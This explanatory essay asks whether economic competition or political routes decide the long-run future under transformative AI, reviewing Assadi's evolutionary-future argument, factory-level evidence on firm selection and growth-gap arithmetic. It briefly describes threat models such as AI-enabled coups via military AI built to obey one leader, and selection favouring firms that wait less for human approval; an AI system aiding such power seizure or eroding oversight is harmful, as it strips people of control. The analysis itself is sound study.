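# Does economic competition decide the long-run future under transformative AI?

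## What does it mean to say that competition decides the future?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do most human work and that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Writers disagree about what would determine the long-run future once such AI exists. Some think economic competition would. In their view, firms, states and AI systems that get more out of the same resources grow, while the others shrink or copy them, and this process determines the outcome even if people would have preferred a different one. Others think competition is too slow or too easily overridden, and that a coup, a propaganda campaign, a law, a treaty or one dominant power would settle the outcome first.

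The two views were debated in 2025 on the discussion site LessWrong. Drago and Laine (2025) had argued in *The Intelligence Curse* that once AI does the work, states and companies lose their incentive to care about ordinary people. In the comments, a reader who admitted to having only skimmed the essays objected that they relied on "relatively weak/slow-acting economic effects", and that AI-enabled coups, propaganda or lobbying were more likely to make humanity lose control. One of the two authors conceded that selection is often slow, but replied that "the time that matters is not necessarily calendar time" and that selection could be fast when it mattered. Chris Leong had made a similar complaint that March in *Chris Leong's Quick takes*, a running thread on another forum. Leong called the new field of "economics of transformative AI" overrated, and expected political science, international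 relations and the history of coups to be better guides to who ends up with power.

### The terms

The definition of transformative AI above has two parts, ability and impact. Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* uses the impact part, and measures impact against the Industrial Revolution. If governments barred very capable AI from most jobs, it would have the ability without the impact. Much of the dispute is about whether governments could keep such a ban in place.

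Economic competition is rivalry for customers, capital, inputs and growth, in which those who produce more from less gain a larger share. It creates selection pressure, the tendency of some practices, organisations or AI systems to spread because they grow or survive better than their rivals. Selection pressure can work in two different ways, which a made-up example helps to distinguish.

Suppose driverless lorries carry 10% of a country's freight. The firms that run them grow by 10% a year, and the firms that employ drivers grow by 2%. Each year the ratio of driverless to ordinary freight rises by a factor of 1.10/1.02, or about 1.08. It starts at 1 to 9, so it takes about 29 years to reach 1 to 1, even if no manager changes their mind. This is selection by replacement, in which better performers outgrow the rest.

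Suppose the managers do the same calculation and buy driverless lorries within three years because they expect to lose otherwise. This is adaptation by foresight, and it leads to much the same outcome in about a tenth of the time. So the claim that economic selection is slow may hold for replacement but not for foresight. But foresight, unlike replacement, also gives managers the chance to ask the government for a ban on driverless lorries.

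A political route would settle the future through force, persuasion, law or agreement instead of market success. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a violent one, in which a head of state has military AI systems built to put that leader's commands first, then uses those systems to seize power. Forethought also expects competitive pressure to rush armies into adopting such systems before the safeguards are ready, so even this route involves some competition.

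The long-run outcome is the arrangement that persists for centuries or longer after the transition is over. It consists of who or what holds the resources and makes the decisions, and what they want. Ten years of mass unemployment would not in themselves be a long-run outcome, though they might lead to one.

### Assadi's evolutionary future

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi, 2023) gives the most careful statement of the idea that competition might decide the future. Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. To apply this definition, we compare what actually happens with what would have happened if the actors who were dominant before the competition began had deliberately chosen the world's course. The future is evolutionary if the two differ significantly and lastingly. Competition could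 cause this by changing what actors want, changing which type of actor is dominant, or producing large side effects on others.

The definition is narrower than it first looks.

The claim that competition decides the future contains no value judgement. An evolutionary future could turn out to be worth choosing. Assadi thinks it might be a catastrophe, because being good is different from being good at spreading, and nobody has shown that the two always go together. Assadi leaves the question of how good or bad it would be to later work.

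Assadi would count a compromise as chosen if it lay within the range of deals the parties could have agreed on at the outset. If the great powers struck such a bargain, they would have chosen the result in this sense, even if none of them would have written it alone and all were somewhat dissatisfied with it.

Competition that somebody set up on purpose doesn't count as deciding the future either. Businesses can compete for customers and politicians for votes in a future that people have chosen. Competition counts only if it grew out of uncoordinated actions that served no common purpose, rather than being instituted by some actor for a reason. This distinction is harder to apply to a market than to an election. A government may deliberately open an industry to competition and find twenty years later that it can't restrain the industry without losing it to other countries. The government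 chose the domestic market but nobody chose the rivalry between countries, and the definition gives no rule for deciding which of the two produced the result.

Assadi also sets extinction aside. Nuclear weapons persist partly because no state will disarm alone, so competition contributes in a loose sense to the risk of extinction, but the term covers only uncontrolled competition that continues without near-term extinction. Assadi treats ignorance separately too, because the paper is about whether actors can coordinate, not whether they know enough about distant consequences to choose a future well, which Assadi doubts anyone does. If a world government mistakenly brought about a future it hated, that future would not count as evolutionary, because competition would not have caused it.

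In Assadi's account, humanity chooses its future if some group of humans at one point decides what goals to give the AI systems that then run civilisation. That group could be a junta, and its future would count as chosen even if nearly everyone else alive detested it. Most of the coups that worried the LessWrong commenter would therefore lead to chosen futures, and avoiding an evolutionary future does not guarantee a free or decent one.

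### How farming spread

Assadi's main historical example is the replacement of hunting and gathering by agriculture. Farming produces more food than foraging on the same land, so it can support more people. As farming populations grew, they came into conflict with foragers over land, and the larger side tended to win. The foragers migrated, died or took up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by agriculture.

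None of these steps requires farmers to live better than foragers. Suppose a valley can feed 50 foragers well or 500 farmers badly (the numbers are invented). The farmers can put ten times as many people into a fight, so they keep the valley unless hunger has made them too weak to fight well. Assadi cites anthropological work which found that early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi answers that it wasn't a mistake, because a mistake needs someone to make it. With Stone Age technology, no one could have asked humanity as a whole whether to take up farming, let alone enforced the answer.

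Assadi hedges this story in a footnote, calling it "at least a plausible interpretation" of the evidence. The footnote cites Diamond's popular essay and a 1991 genetic study of Europe by Robert Sokal and colleagues, who argued for "demic diffusion", meaning that farming spread because farmers moved and brought it with them. Alternatively, foragers may have stayed where they were and learned to farm from their neighbours. Movement of farmers is close to pure selection by replacement, while copying is closer to adaptation, which may have been forced or willing. The mix of the two could also have varied from place to place, and a genetic study of one continent can't settle the matter for the others.

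The weakest part of the story is Assadi's claim that the destruction of the foraging way of life was "probably not" what most people would have chosen. That is a guess about people who left no writing, based mainly on early farmers' poor health. But foragers might have seen that neighboring farmers were thin and still wanted their stored grain or larger families. Households chose to plant fields, even though none of them chose for farming to spread across the world. It is better established that farming supported more people on the same land, that it ended up nearly everywhere, and that nobody was in a position to decide otherwise. Assadi's definition of an evolutionary future also depends on the claim about preferences, because it excludes any result that most people would have welcomed, even one that nobody planned.

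Farming is also an awkward example of economic competition in particular. By Assadi's account, the farmers fought the foragers for land rather than undercutting them on price, and they won because their higher output gave them an advantage in fighting. Assadi's "competition between actors" covers both the violence and the productivity behind it, but the narrower thesis about markets does not. Farming shows that productivity can decide who wins a violent contest. That might matter a good deal for AI, but this is not evidence that markets settle the outcome before violence does.

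### Three claims that need separate evidence

The claim that competition decides the future could mean that competition shapes outcomes, that it shapes them before politics does, or that its effect is permanent. It is easy to confuse these meanings.

Competition shaped the outcome in the case of agriculture, but only part of the effect was permanent. Farming societies displaced foragers and dominated the world for thousands of years. Foraging never came back, but the Industrial Revolution transformed the farming societies in turn.

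Nuclear power is evidence that a competitive advantage can go unused as long as the laws restricting it hold. Assadi observes that many countries restrict civilian nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. On this view, a country that relaxed its rules could become more competitive, because it could use more energy without the illness and lost working hours that come from burning fossil fuels. Assadi grants that the example is controversial, and a defender of competition could answer that the advantage is too small for any country to have lost much by forgoing it. Even a small unused advantage supports the claim, but it doesn't show what would happen if the advantage were enormous, as it might be with AI that does most work.

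Competition may not shape the outcome at all for people whom rivals cannot reach. Before farmers could cross the ocean, remote foragers such as the Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean, faced no pressure from agriculture, and some Andamanese still live by foraging today. Distance gave them what Assadi calls a strong defensive advantage, meaning that they could ignore their competitors and survive. Better ships later ended that protection for the islands in general, so this exemption also depended on the state of technology.

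Permanence can also come without competition. Some political constitutions and many features of the world religions go back to decisions that could easily have gone another way, and they have lasted without obviously being the most competitive arrangement available. So showing that competition in particular has a permanent effect requires a mechanism, and Assadi offers two. Technological progress might eventually stop, and the practices that are advantageous at that point could then stay advantageous and dominant indefinitely. Or competition might change what the dominant actors value, so that even if they later gained full control over events, they would use it to pursue aims that competition had given them.

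The first of these mechanisms seems to conflict with the reply in the LessWrong thread. Assadi thinks that rapid technological change *weakens* selection, because institutions suited to one level of technology don't have time to spread before the next level arrives and favours something else. According to the reply, selection could be quick when change is quick. Both can be right if firms and practices are also replaced faster, but then the strength of selection depends on how fast they are replaced relative to how fast technology changes, and neither text estimates that ratio.

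On this classification, the dispute over *The Intelligence Curse* is mostly about which would come first, a coup or the effects of economic incentives. The commenter could accept that economic incentives shape societies and still hold that a coup would come sooner. The author therefore needed those incentives to act quickly, and conceded that a single dominant power or good enough coordination could escape selection altogether. Assadi's case depends much less on which happens first. It concerns the whole of the future, and Assadi argues only that nobody should rule out an evolutionary future, using a calculation that gives a lower bound on its probability. On that timescale, even a complete political victory might not decide the outcome. Assadi points out that a world government that lasted a million years and then broke up into rival states would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the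 time left before the Earth can no longer support life.

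## How fast does competition select in markets today?

The *Intelligence Curse* co-author who conceded that economic selection is often slow did not estimate its speed. Economists have argued about selection among firms since 1950, and in recent decades they have measured it using census records of individual factories. Their results give a rough idea of the speed, at least for firms run by people.

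### What selection needs

In *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow*, Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014) borrow three requirements for selection from evolutionary biology: firms must vary in some trait, the trait must be linked to growth, and the trait must persist. Among competing bakeries, for example, there would be nothing to select if all the ovens were the same. If some bakeries had better ovens but their owners spent the extra profit on holidays, those bakeries would earn more without growing. And if the bakeries swapped ovens at random every year, none would stay ahead for long enough to matter.

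Selection requires something that persists, as genes do in organisms. For firms, Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) propose habits and routines in *The Firm as an Interactor*. One person's habit produces behaviour that a colleague copies until it becomes their own habit, usually with some changes. The firm carries these routines, and whether they spread or vanish depends partly on how well the firm does.

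### Alchian, Friedman and Winter

The modern argument starts with Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian argued that profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. He objected to the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit because, under uncertainty, every action has a range of possible outcomes, so an instruction to maximise profit doesn't tell a manager what to do. Suppose wages rise and no firm changes its workforce. Firms that already used less labour per machine now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour through replacement alone.

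Alchian didn't think real economies worked by replacement alone. In the paper's analogy with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Alchian also stressed that a firm only has to beat its actual competitors, just as a runner can win a race in which everyone loafs.

Friedman (1953) argued that economists could treat surviving firms as if they maximised profit. A business that happened to act as a profit maximiser would gain resources and expand, and one that didn't would shrink unless it got outside support. Critics had asked businessmen how they made decisions and found little profit maximising, but Friedman thought this was about as useful as asking octogenarians the secret of their long lives. As *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) points out, Friedman's claim is much stronger than Alchian's, which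 was only that relatively better firms win.

Sidney Winter tested the stronger claim with formal models in a 1964 dissertation. According to Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, Winter distinguished a firm's actions from the rules that produce them, such as those for pricing and investment. The rules have to persist, because competition has nothing stable to select if a firm's behaviour this year is unrelated to its behaviour last year. Winter also assumed that profitable firms reinvest and grow while loss-making firms shrink. Even then, some non-maximising firms could survive, because the process could stop at a price where every remaining firm earned zero profit and had no reason to grow or shrink. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), Winter wrote that Friedman's conclusion was sensitive to assumptions on several key issues that Friedman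 had not mentioned.

The assumption that firms reinvest their profits can fail. Holm and colleagues note that owners differ in how much they want to expand, and that a growing firm may have to offer higher wages to attract staff. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes Dutta and Radner's finding that a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A different policy would keep the firm in business longer but earn its owners less on average.

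Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, proved a result more favourable to Friedman. If firms can fund themselves only from retained earnings and their owners are equally patient, a profit maximiser with consistently higher returns drives out a non-maximiser. But prices change as firms grow, and this alters which firms are most profitable. Blume and Easley construct examples in which the market cycles forever instead of settling at the efficient outcome. Adding a capital market doesn't reliably help, since investors with mistaken beliefs may grow richer and keep funding bad firms.

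### The arithmetic of growth gaps

Suppose one group of firms grows at a rate g1 and another at a rate g2, both compounding continuously. After t years, the groups have grown by factors of e^(g1·t) and e^(g2·t), so the ratio of the first group's size to the second's has been multiplied by e^((g1−g2)t).

A group with 1% of the market starts at a ratio of 1 to 99. It has half the market when the ratio is 1 to 1, so the ratio must rise 99-fold. Setting e^((g1−g2)t) equal to 99 and taking logarithms gives

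t = ln(99) / (g1 − g2), or about 4.6 divided by the growth gap.

If growth rates differ by one percentage point a year, the faster grower takes about 460 years (4.6/0.01) to go from 1% of the market to half, and another 460 to reach 99%.

| Growth gap, percentage points a year | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 919 | 439 |
| 1 | 460 | 220 |
| 5 | 92 | 44 |
| 10 | 46 | 22 |

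In the formula, the speed of selection depends only on the difference between rivals' growth rates. The relative sizes of two groups growing at 30% and 31% a year shift no faster than those of groups growing at 1% and 2%. Even a large economic boom does not speed up selection if it raises everyone's growth rate equally.

The formula also assumes that the gap lasts, which is generous. In his survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), Chad Syverson reports that a plant typically keeps 60% to 80% of its productivity lead from one year to the next. If it keeps 70%, and its growth advantage is proportional to its lead, a plant that grows 5 points faster than its rivals this year will grow 3.5 points faster next year and about 2.5 the year after. Over all future years, these advantages add up to only about 17 points, so a group of such plants with 1% of the market would end up with about 1.2%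 and stay there. Leads probably fade more slowly than this, because errors in measuring productivity make them look more temporary than they are, but the formula's 460-year figure still requires a one-point advantage to last the whole time.

Replacement is only part of how an industry changes. The geneticist George Price devised a mathematical identity, which Holm and colleagues apply to firms, that splits the change in a trait's industry average into two parts. One part comes from firms with high and low values of the trait growing at different rates, and the other comes from firms themselves changing. Suppose two firms have equal numbers of workers, and one makes 110 units per worker while the other makes 90, for an average of 100. If the better firm's share of the workers rises from 50% to 52%, the average rises to 100.4. If the worse firm also reaches 95 by copying some of the better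 firm's methods, the average rises to 102.8, so copying adds 2.4 units, six times as much as replacement.

### What factory records show

Plants making the same thing differ widely in productivity, which they would not if competition quickly removed inefficient producers. In US manufacturing, Syverson found that a plant at the 90th percentile of its narrowly defined industry made 1.92 times as much output from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow (2009), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, found ratios above 5 to 1 in China and India. Some of the difference reflects errors in the data, or prices and quality rather than efficiency, but few economists think these explain all of it.

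So selection has plenty of variation to work on. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, estimated how much selection contributed to productivity growth by comparing US manufacturing plants in 1977 and 1987. Productivity rose by about 10% over the decade. Improvements within plants that stayed open accounted for 48% of the rise, and the replacement of closing plants by new ones for 26%. Another 34% came from plants that grew while becoming more productive, which mixes selection with improvement. Surprisingly, the movement of production towards plants that were already more productive in 1977 contributed minus 8%.

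These shares depend on the method. If one weights plants by their average size over the decade instead of their 1977 size, improvement within plants accounts for about two thirds of the growth, and the contribution from movement between plants becomes slightly positive. But even if one credits selection with everything except improvement within plants, it raised productivity by about 5% in ten years, or half a per cent a year, which is a useful gain but too slow to radically change a society quickly.

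The same three economists found in a 2006 study that almost all the growth in labour productivity in US retailing during the 1990s came from more productive new shops displacing much less productive ones that closed. Much of this came from national chains opening branches. A chain can repeat the same routines in hundreds of places, whereas the owner of a single shop may find them hard to learn. Selection seems to be much faster when a successful organisation can easily reproduce itself.

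Markets select firms partly on demand for their products, not only on productivity. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied makers of simple products such as ready-mixed concrete and ice, for which they could separate physical output from price. Demand for a plant's product mattered more to its survival than its physical efficiency did, so a less efficient plant can outlast a more efficient one if demand for its product is stronger.

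Recent measures of business dynamism suggest that selection in the United States weakened before the present wave of AI. New firms made up about 12% of all US firms in the late 1980s and about 8% after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and colleagues (2020) examined why jobs also moved between businesses less over time. They found that shocks to firms' productivity had become more varied, but that firms hired or cut fewer workers in response to a given shock.

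Applications to start a business in the United States rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to about 5.5 million in 2023. Most applicants never hire anyone, so the increase is weaker evidence of a revival than it looks.

### How bad management survives

Management is a good test of Friedman's argument because better methods are often public knowledge. For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, 2007), interviewers telephoned managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and scored 18 practices, such as tracking output and dealing with poor performers, from 1 to 5. The interviewers didn't know how the firms were performing, and the managers didn't know they were being scored. Firms with better scores had higher productivity, profits and survival rates, as we would expect if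 competition selects for good management. Yet a long tail of badly run firms remained, especially where competition was weak or a family had passed control to the eldest son.

A survey can't show that management caused the difference in performance, so Bloom and colleagues ran an experiment in large Indian textile firms (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013). They gave randomly chosen plants five months of free consulting on basic practices such as recording defects and organising stock. The control plants got one month of diagnosis. Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year.

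Many owners hadn't adopted the practices earlier because they had never heard of them or didn't believe they would be profitable. Competitors didn't force them to, because import tariffs kept foreign cloth out and the better-run local firms couldn't easily expand. Owners trusted only relatives to run a plant, so the number of adult sons and brothers limited a firm's growth. This looks like a fairly complete account of how selection fails, since owners didn't copy the useful practices and the firms that had them didn't grow much. When the researchers returned about eight years later, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted.

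### Becker's prediction about discrimination

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker analysed employers who dislike hiring Black workers and will give up profit to avoid it. If enough employers do this, Black workers' wages fall below those of equally productive white workers. Unprejudiced employers can then hire Black workers at the lower wage, earn more and expand. With enough competition and free entry, discriminating employers should lose market share and eventually disappear.

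Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) ran the largest relevant hiring experiment, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, assigning distinctively Black or white names at random. Employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with Black names. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. Discrimination therefore persisted among some of the most successful firms in the country more than sixty years after Becker's book, despite laws against it.

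Becker may still have been right about the direction of the pressure. In the same experiment, the companies with larger racial gaps tended to be less profitable. Devah Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, followed up New York employers from a 2004 hiring experiment. By 2010, 36% of those that had discriminated had closed, compared with 17% of the others. Both results fit Becker's theory, but Pager's sample was small, and neither result shows that discrimination caused the lower profits or the closures, since badly managed firms may both discriminate more and do worse.

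The growth-gap formula suggests why the pressure could be real but have little effect. Suppose a discriminating firm pays 5% more than it needs to for a fifth of its labour, and labour is 60% of its costs (these numbers are invented). Its total costs are then 0.6% too high. If each percentage point of cost became a percentage point of yearly growth, the fairer firms would need about 770 years to go from half the market to 99%. Becker's mechanism also applies only when discrimination costs the employer money. If customers are prejudiced, an employer who discriminates to please them may earn more, and competition will then favour discrimination.

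### What slows selection down

**Market power** protects inefficient firms from better rivals. Concrete hardens and is costly to transport, so each plant competes mainly with its neighbours. *Market Structure and Productivity* (Syverson, 2004) found that areas with denser demand, where customers could switch suppliers more easily, had higher average productivity and fewer very inefficient plants. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes work by William Barnett on large organisations whose institutional advantages shield them from failure. Weak large organisations survive alongside strong ones, so the large survivors are weaker competitors than the small ones.

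Friedman's argument made an exception for firms that receive resources from outside. That exception can be large, as it was in Japan in the 1990s. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, described banks that kept lending to firms that would otherwise have failed. Industries with more of these "zombies" created fewer jobs and had lower productivity growth, because the zombies kept workers and customers that healthier firms could have used. Open government subsidies can have the same effect.

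Regulation can also keep efficient firms from growing. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many firms just below that size. Some of these firms would presumably have grown larger without the laws. Such laws may be worthwhile, but they stop some of the better firms from taking over their markets.

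Luck explains more of firms' survival than the survivors tend to think. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair stopping when the winner of the first toss is back to even. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Someone studying the leaders in those pairs might well credit their methods, though only luck put them ahead. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, which *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* summarises, luck can even make selection favour *less* skilled firms. This happens when luck persists from year to year and extreme luck is fairly common, because the very best results then come mostly from luck.

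The speed of selection depends the most on how easily rivals can copy a practice. In *Hybrid Corn*, Zvi Griliches (1957) found that Iowa farmers went from planting about 10% of their corn with hybrid seed to about 90% in roughly four years. Farmers saw their neighbours' yields and bought the seed. If the change had come only from adopters displacing other farmers, the adopters' acreage would have had to grow about 110 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, and nothing like that happened. The Indian weavers also had a profitable method available, but it consisted of many small routines that were hard to evaluate from outside, and it spread poorly even with free lessons.

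### How far this applies to AI

The growth-gap formula is only arithmetic, so it would apply to AI-run firms as much as to bakeries, but the measured gaps may not. Every firm in these studies needed people to manage and staff it, and several limits on growth came from that need, most obviously the Indian owners' shortage of brothers. Growth gaps between AI-run firms might be much larger, but the factory records can't settle the question because they include no firms that could run without people.

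The records count against the argument that AI-run firms would take over simply because they were more efficient. Within US industries, some plants are commonly nearly twice as productive as others, and the less productive plants often stay open for years. To replace other firms, AI-run firms would also have to use their advantage to grow, which requires capital, customers and permission to operate. Governments control permission to operate and influence access to capital and customers.

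Existing firms could also adopt AI. This could take a few years if using AI to run a firm is like planting hybrid corn, with obvious results and a product anyone can buy, or decades if it spreads like good management in Indian textile mills.

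## Would transformative AI make selection faster?

The *Intelligence Curse* co-author who conceded that selection is often slow gave three reasons to expect it to speed up. Faster technological change makes selection pressure work faster. Pressure can also build for years with no visible effect and then act suddenly in a crisis. And actors who can plan can see which practice is winning and adopt it before rivals replace them. AI could plausibly strengthen all of these effects, but the co-author didn't estimate the size of any of them.

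### When faster growth means faster selection

To find how many years a group with 1% of the market needs to reach half, we divide 4.6 by the growth gap. At a gap of 30 percentage points a year, the group needs 4.6/0.30, or about 15 years, and another 15 to reach 99%. At a gap of one point, it needs 460 years to reach half. These figures assume continuous compounding. If growth compounds once a year, a group growing at 32% while the rest grow at 2% needs about 18 years to reach half. The same arithmetic applies to a country that outgrows the others.

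The 30 points have to be a difference between rivals' growth rates. If AI raised every firm's growth from 2% to 32% a year, a firm with 1% of the market would be about 64 times larger after 15 years but would still have 1% of the market. This could happen if all firms rented the same AI models at the same price and used them equally well.

Suppose two groups of firms grow at 2% and 3% a year, and AI makes everything they do 15 times faster, including learning, investing and building. They then grow at 30% and 45%, so the gap widens from 1 point to 15 and the wait falls from 460 years to about 31. In this case the co-author was right that calendar time is the wrong measure. If AI instead adds 28 points to both growth rates, the groups grow at 30% and 31%, and the wait is still 460 years. The economy would have to double about 200 times in that period, which is physically absurd.

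Current data don't show which case is closer to the truth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. A gap could therefore open between heavy users and the rest. They also found that the firms producing AI models had grown extremely fast and made up a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. This growth gap already exists, but sellers of a new product often grow fast at first.

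The leaders can grow 30 percentage points faster than everyone else even if the whole market grows at only 2% a year, but the rest eventually shrink. While the leaders hold 1% of the market, they grow at nearly 32% and the rest at 1.7%. By the time the leaders hold half, they grow at 17% and the rest shrink by 13% a year. For the rest to keep growing at 2%, the whole market would have to be growing at 17% by then. Selection this fast therefore requires either very rapid overall growth or a steep decline in the losing part of the economy, where owners and workers would have every reason to ask their government to stop it.

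### When rapid change prevents selection

The best argument against the co-author's view comes from Assadi, who draws on work by the political scientist Allan Dafoe to argue that rapid technological change weakens selection. In biology, a selective sweep happens when an advantageous variant spreads through a whole population. Technology that keeps changing can cut such sweeps short. Assadi's example is the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a mistake only if the next war will be different. If wars never changed, armies that failed to prepare for the last one would lose.

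We can put the disagreement into the formula by asking how long an advantage lasts. If a practice gives its users a growth gap g for D years, the ratio of users to non-users rises by a factor of e^(g·D). For users' share to rise from 1% to half, g·D must be at least 4.6. The gaps and durations below are invented.

| Growth gap, percentage points a year | Years the advantage lasts | Share reached, starting from 1% |
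|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 2.7% |
| 30 | 20 | 80% |
| 30 | 5 | 4.3% |
| 100 | 5 | 60% |

If AI made growth gaps six times wider but made practices obsolete six times sooner, each practice would spread as far as before. The co-author is right if growth gaps widen by a larger factor than the one by which practices become obsolete sooner, and Assadi is right if they widen by a smaller one. Nobody can yet measure either factor for an economy in which AI does most of the work.

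Assadi's objection is weaker when successive technologies reward the same underlying trait. Each generation of AI might favour a different way of organising a firm, but all of them might favour firms that wait less for human approval. Suppose there are ten generations of five years each, and in every one these firms grow 10 percentage points a year faster than others. No single way of organising a firm spreads far in five years, but over the full 50 years g times D comes to 5, and firms that wait less for approval go from 1% of the market to 60%. Rapid change therefore seems to protect society less from a trend that continues across generations than from particular practices.

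Even if the objection is right, selection may only be delayed. Assadi expects that selection may again have time to act on institutions if technological change slows or stops. On this view, the apparent weakness of selection in the modern world is a poor guide to the long run, and selection might be strongest after an AI boom, once technology had settled down.

### Crises

The co-author's example of sudden selection was the World Wars, which quickly changed the structure of states. Firms could go through something similar. In ordinary years, an inefficient firm can survive on reserves, loans and loyal customers, as Japan's zombie firms did. A crisis can use up all of these at once, and differences between firms that had been harmless for decades then determine which ones survive.

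A crisis can speed selection up a lot, though one is rarely enough. Suppose 5% of AI-run firms and 30% of human-run firms fail in a single bad year. The ratio of AI-run to human-run firms rises by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, about as much as it would rise in 30 years if AI-run firms grew one percentage point faster per year. But a group that started with 1% of the market would need 15 such crises to reach half. A crisis adds more market share to a group that is already large. The same bad year would take a group from 40% to about 47%.

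Crises may also favour different firms from the ones that were winning before. A firm that keeps a large cash reserve grows slowly in good years but can survive a crisis that bankrupts a more efficient firm with heavy debts. Governments also often rescue failing firms in a crisis, which can weaken selection when the argument requires it to be strongest.

Another answer, from the LessWrong commenter, was that fast progress, crises and better planning would help coups, propaganda and lobbying at least as much as they would help economic selection. If so, AI could speed up selection without making it more likely to take effect first.

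### Adopting before being replaced

The argument from planning is the best of the three, because adaptation by foresight doesn't depend on the growth gap. Iowa farmers, for example, switched to hybrid corn in a few years without displacing one another. The co-author added that AI would increase the world's planning ability, so competitors who don't coordinate should converge on the efficient practice sooner.

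However, rapid change also makes planning harder. A farmer could see a neighbour's yield over the fence, but a manager deciding how to reorganise a company around AI has much less evidence. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effects on aggregate productivity still appeared small, and that the recent pickup in US productivity probably reflected factors that predated the spread of generative AI. Managers will therefore tend to converge on what they *believe* is competitive, and some will be wrong.

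Adaptation also changes less than replacement does. Once every firm has adopted a practice, no firm grows faster because of it, so the practice no longer causes some firms to replace others. The same owners may still hold the resources and want the same things. Adaptation can lead firms to stop employing people just as surely as replacement can, but it can also help existing owners keep resources that might otherwise pass to owners or AI systems with different aims.

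### The case for explosive growth

If the world economy grew very fast, growth rates could differ widely without anyone shrinking. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) set the usual threshold for explosive growth, which is gross world product growing by more than 30% a year. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. Davidson explained the acceleration by a feedback loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in the late 19th century, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI systems that could replace human workers and researchers would restore it, because an economy can use its output to build more AI systems.

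Economists call an input accumulable if investment can increase it. Machines are accumulable and human labour mostly isn't. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out what would happen if labour became accumulable too. In their simplest model, output is

Y = A·K^β,

where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital, which now includes AI workers. β measures how output responds to capital alone: if β is 1, doubling the capital doubles the output. Research raises A, but each advance makes the next one harder. With λ for the returns to extra research spending and φ for how quickly ideas get harder to find, growth keeps accelerating if

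λ/φ + β > 1.

Using existing estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu found that this holds for β as low as 0.68.

They also tried a model with no technological progress. In that model, if the hardware and electricity for an AI worker cost about $15,000, an economy that saved 20% of its income could grow by 30% a year just by building more AI workers and more capital for them to use. The cost figure depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. They thought explosive growth would be unlikely at 2023 hardware prices if the true amount were ten times higher than the estimate.

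The main objection is that some tasks will stay slow or expensive and hold back the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu answered that even strong bottlenecks leave room for a large one-off gain. In one of their examples, AI automates 90% of tasks, and the economy moves all its other resources to the remaining 10%. Output rises about 32-fold, or about 41% a year if this would happen over ten years. But the example assumes an unlimited supply of AI work. If AI supplied only nine times as much work on each automated task as people did before, output could rise at most about tenfold.

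Erdil and Besiroglu took regulation more seriously than most other objections, but still thought it unlikely to block explosive growth. Assadi's example of nuclear power might suggest otherwise, since many countries have restricted it for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu thought nuclear weapons were the better comparison, because advanced AI would bring much larger economic and military gains than nuclear energy. They also pointed out that England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers got the technology out anyway. Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

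### Estimates from 2026

Recent growth theory has concentrated on bottlenecks, or weak links, in production. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti showed that automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes every weak link. The same paper proposes that the last weak link will be verification, meaning people checking AI's work. Even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% left to human oversight would hold back growth.

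Science already shows signs of this. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of demand for checking AI's output, so delays at later stages offset some of the time saved.

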